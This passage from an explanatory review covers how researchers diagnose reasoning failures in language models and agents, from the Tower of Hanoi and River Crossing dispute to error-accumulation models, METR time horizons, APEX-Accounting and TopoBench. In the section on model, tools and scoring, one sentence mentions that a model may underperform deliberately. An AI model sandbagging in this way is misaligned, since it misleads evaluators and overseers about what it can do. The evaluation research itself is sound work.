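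Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date. The designs are still useful because anyone can create new rewrites after a model's training has ended.

### The dispute over puzzles

The reverse design keeps the type of problem the same and changes its complexity. Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles of adjustable size to test reasoning models, which are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

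Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size (about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi), both kinds almost always failed. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a general way.

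Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that faults in the tests explained the results. In River Crossing, the larger puzzles used a boat that held three people, which cannot get six or more pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues had counted every attempt at these impossible puzzles as a failure. They accepted this point and dropped those sizes from the revised paper, but noted that most of the models they tested already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

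Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easy because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across after 197 crossings. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to split them up without breaking the rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with the three-pair puzzle, so the early failures that Shojaee and colleagues emphasise in the models they tested are not common to all reasoning models.

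The size of a puzzle is a poor measure of its difficulty. *NOLLI* (2026), a collection of 15 types of puzzle, sets its difficulty levels by measured results. An obvious measure of size, such as the number of variables, increased from the easy level to the hard level in only eight of the 15 types. In two types, the harder puzzles were shorter.

Lawsen's other objection was that a full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi might not fit in the model's answer. At about 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but most models failed before reaching nine disks. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. Some had written that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

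Stopping early can't be the main explanation. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and a model that only stopped early would have made no wrong moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked for only a few moves at a time, each time from the current position, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks.

Lawsen then asked four models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. These models could produce the general method, even though models made mistakes when they had to write out every move. But the program is a standard beginners' exercise and is widely available online, so the models may have memorized it.

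### Small mistakes in long answers

A model's accuracy can fall sharply on larger puzzles even if it is just as reliable on each move. If it makes each move correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of perfectly solving a puzzle that takes $2^n-1$ moves is $p^{2^n-1}$.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if 99.9% of moves are right | Perfect solutions if 99% of moves are right |
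|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | Under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | Practically none |

A developer who plotted only the perfect solutions would see a collapse, even though the model had not changed. The remedy is to catch mistakes as they happen. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves, by splitting the puzzle into single moves and voting on each.

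But a constant rate of mistakes doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If the rate were constant, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves in both puzzles.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors build up inside the model as the task gets longer, and that the answer goes wrong when their total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy is

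$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

where $c$ is the length of the task, $r$ is the amount of noise, $q$ is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and $\Gamma$ and $\gamma$ are the complete and incomplete gamma functions. When $q$ is 2, this simplifies to $1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% for a task of length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant rate of mistakes that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% and 40% at the other two lengths. Under Raju and Netrapalli's formula, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, which looks even more like a sudden loss of ability.

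They tested the formula on three models and eight tasks, including arithmetic, reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. A different assumption about how the errors add up fitted about as well, so the results support the idea that errors accumulate but do not show how.

Koplow and colleagues tried to rule out both memorisation and accumulated mistakes. They generated random rules that turn a row of 0s and 1s into a label of 0 or 1. Each rule combines many terms, and the model has to find them in order. At each step, the researchers supply the first $g$ terms and some new rows in which only the next term is unknown. The label of each row is

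$$y = \big(a_1M_1(v)\oplus\dots\oplus a_gM_g(v)\big)\oplus M_{g+1}(v)$$

Here $M_j(v)$ is the value of term $j$ for that row, $a_j$ is 1 if the term is switched on and 0 if it is off, and $\oplus$ gives 1 when the two values it joins differ. If the label is 1 and the known terms combine to 1, the unknown term must be 0. The model has to work out this value for every row and find the term that fits them all.

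The rules are random, so their solutions are extremely unlikely to appear in any training data. Mistakes at earlier steps don't carry over, because the researchers supply the correct terms each time. Accuracy still collapsed as $g$ grew, sooner for small models than for the leading ones, but not when the models could write and run code. The models had all the information they needed and could write the method as a program, so the failures seem to have come from doing a long calculation in text.

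Other tests are meant to show what goes wrong within a long answer. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and asks it to write down each move and the resulting position. If the move is wrong, the model has misapplied the strategy. If the move is right but the position is wrong, the model has lost track of the disks. Format can also cause failures. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) compared puzzles that models had to solve in one answer with the same puzzles played one step at a time, without the strict format rules. Some models' irregular drops in accuracy disappeared, but all eight models still solved almost none of the hardest puzzles.

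### Searching long lists

The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi doubles with every disk, which makes it a strange test of reasoning. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that grows more gradually. The model gets a shuffled list of one-way connections between numbered points and has to find a path from one point to another. The main measure of complexity is lookahead, the number of steps ahead the model must search to tell which first step is right. In a second version, the connections become statements with invented words, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and the model has to give the next step of a proof.

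OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96% on an older set of path problems, but the average lookahead in that set was less than 2. On the new problems, the reasoning models' accuracy fell abruptly at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and in the proofs at about 16 to 32. Scores on the proofs then levelled off near 50% when there were two possible first steps and near 25% when there were four. Guessing would give the same scores, so they are not evidence of any remaining ability.

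The two reasoning models rarely reached their output limits, so a lack of space does not explain the drop. Rameshkumar and colleagues attribute it to limited reasoning, but one of their results suggests that the models specifically had trouble finding the next connection in the list. Models failed even on long chains with no branches, where they only had to follow one connection to the next. When the researchers listed the connections in the order of travel, which made the next one easy to find, every model was nearly perfect on paths of the same length.

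The researchers also read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's answers that wrongly reported no path. In 15, the model had missed a necessary connection partway along, then usually reasoned correctly about the wrong branch. These errors look like failures to find information in a long text, which would fit Raju and Netrapalli's explanation.

Some of the claims in *The Illusion of Thinking* still hold. Reasoning models of 2025 did make mistakes in long written solutions that they had room to finish, even when told the method. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs should be discarded, as should comparisons between puzzles based on the number of moves. The broader claim that reasoning collapses does not follow from the evidence, because small mistakes in carrying out a known method can produce the same drop in accuracy. Nobody has fully explained why the models wrote less reasoning on the largest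 puzzles.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Tasks for agents have no single measure of size such as the number of disks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the time that a skilled person needs to complete the task. It fits a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The formula is a characteristic curve in which difficulty is the logarithm of human time.

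METR has found that the time horizons of leading models on software tasks double within months, so a failure that is normal in one model may be surprising in its successor.

A developer can use the horizon to judge whether a failure is surprising. If a model has a horizon of 18 hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, it should complete 90% of two-hour tasks and more than 99% of ten-minute ones. A failure on a ten-minute task would need another explanation, such as a broken tool or a faulty test.

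Like the other human measures, human time does not depend on AI results, but it mixes different kinds of difficulty. At one move every two seconds, a person would need more than two hours to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, although each move is easy. Finding one subtle fault in a program might take just as long. The time also depends on the person, and the program's author would probably find the fault sooner than a newcomer.

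### The model, its tools or the scoring

When an agent fails, the cause may be the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools), or the scoring. A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case its results do not measure what it can do.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 accounting tasks set in ten fictional companies. The tasks have about 14 criteria each on average, and another language model decides whether the answer meets each one. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria.

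As in the benchmark audits, accounting experts first checked low-scoring attempts by hand to confirm that the model had made a mistake. The researchers then had a language model label the cause of failure in 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Mistakes in reasoning accounted for 59% of Muse Spark 1.1's failures, 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 79% of Claude Fable 5's. None of the 74 was labeled as a mistake in using tools. Typically, the model found the right documents but applied the wrong rule to them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission to release $15,000.

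Eight of the models also repeated the tasks in a second harness, which could divide work between several copies of the model. Average scores rose by only 1.2 points. Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points, the only change clearly larger than chance. This supports the view that most failures came from the models, but only for these two harnesses. Both provided the same 91 basic tools, and a tool that neither offered might have helped.

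The spending limit made far more difference for some models. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a limit of $1 per task and 55.2% with a limit of $50. Within a fixed limit, however, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, because harder tasks both cost more and produced worse answers. A developer who looked at only one limit could easily conclude, wrongly, that spending more lowers scores.

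Giving each failure a single label is a problem when the model has made more than one mistake. In one worked example, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check how a law firm had recorded costs it paid for clients, and the model missed $23,500 in fees. It had not opened the document that explained how to treat them, so the researchers classified the failure as incomplete information gathering. But the model had also made a reasoning mistake by taking a balance of zero as proof that nothing was missing. Correcting either mistake might have led it to the fees.

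The scoring deserves more suspicion than Benchek and colleagues give it. The scoring model agreed with experts on 97.1% of criteria, so its errors make little difference to an average score. But the researchers also report how often agents meet every criterion of a task, and there small scoring errors add up. The scoring model wrongly rejected 2.6% of the criteria that experts said an answer had met. If these errors are independent, a perfect answer to a task with 14 criteria would be marked as failing at least one of them about 30% of the time. An agent that gave a perfect answer in all eight attempts would pass all eight only about 5% of the time. The most consistent agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. That result is therefore weaker evidence of unreliable agents than it seems, although the scoring errors may well be concentrated in a few unclear criteria,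 in which case they would affect fewer tasks.

The tasks seem mostly sound. Independent experts solved 20 of them from scratch, and their answers conflicted with the official answers on only one. Because the sample is so small, the true share of faulty tasks could be anywhere from almost none to about a quarter.

### Labels for failed attempts

In *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, Vira and Harris (2026) used a language model for the whole diagnosis. They gave three models 285 problems about space and shape, such as planning a route through a maze or dividing a set of points into triangles. A program scored each answer. GPT-5.2 then read each low-scoring attempt, along with the program's findings, and chose one of five labels: the tested model gave up, solved an easier problem, reasoned at length without reaching an answer, made a single slip, or gave an answer that was right in each part but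 wrong as a whole.

These labels describe what a failure looks like more than what caused it. A model might give up because the problem is too complex, or because it overestimates how long the calculation will take. When the models could run code and search the web, the share of failures labelled as giving up fell from 68% to 44% for GPT-5.2 but tripled for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Changing the conditions was more informative. With tools, all three models gained between 36 and 56 points on the triangle problems, because a standard program does the calculation. This suggests they understood what the problems asked for but could not do the calculation in text. On a task about levelling terrain, all three scored zero with or without tools. Vira and Harris also varied the output limit on their simplest group of problems. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 4% with about 1,000 tokens to 76% with about 33,000,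 then stopped rising. Output limits can therefore explain failures when the limit is low, but not the quarter of problems the model still got wrong when the limit was high.

Another way to find the faulty step is to supply correct answers to the others. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, did this with multi-step questions, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. They first gave the model the steps and their answers, and asked only which steps depended on which. They then withheld the answers, and finally the steps as well. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Qwen3-32B scored 0.985 for connecting the steps in the first test but 0.419 for answering them in the second. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.899 and 0.625. Qwen therefore needs more help than Llama with answering the individual steps, and less with planning how they connect.

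The scoring may have affected this result too. GPT-5 scored 0.468 for its answers, well below the much older Llama model. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the official one, so a correct full-sentence answer scores lower than a correct one-word answer.

### Frequent errors and harmful errors

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the most common errors in failed attempts are the ones that cause failure. It used grid puzzles such as Bridges, in which the player joins numbered islands with the right number of bridges, and Undead, in which the player places monsters among mirrors. A language model labelled the errors in 455 failed attempts by DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers then gave DeepSeek the first part of a solution to new puzzles, with one kind of error inserted, and let it continue.

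| Error | Share of failed attempts | Points lost on Bridges | Points lost on Undead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same reasoning | 33% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Committing early to a wrong path | 32% | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Losing track of the board | 18% | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| Breaking a rule of the puzzle | 4% | 10.6 | 11.3 |

The paper's introduction reports an effect of about 11 points for an early wrong path on both puzzles, which conflicts with the detailed result for Bridges. Repeated reasoning was the most common of the four errors but did no measurable harm. Models probably repeat themselves because they are stuck. The label "giving up" was even more common, appearing in 76% of failed attempts, but usually after the reasoning had gone wrong. A developer who tried to fix the most frequent errors first would have wasted the effort.

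Maniparambil and colleagues emphasise how harmful rule-breaking is for something so rare. But the number of failures an error causes depends on its frequency as well as its harm. If rule-breaking occurs in only 4% of failures, preventing it would fix few of them, unless the labelling model overlooked many cases. Committing early to a wrong path is common and harmful, so it is the better target. It also seems hard to fix with instructions. The researchers tried 11 versions of the prompt, including some that told the model to plan or showed it how to recover from mistakes, and none clearly improved its results on hard puzzles.

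Changing how the puzzle was written had a much larger effect. The original grids used text symbols, which the models' software often split into tokens that covered parts of more than one square. When the researchers wrote the same Bridges puzzles as rows of comma-separated numbers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 58% to 95%. The puzzles were no less complex, so most of its failures on Bridges had come from reading the grid. The same change lowered DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on Undead from 44% to 18%, so a developer would have to test the format separately for each model and type of puzzle.
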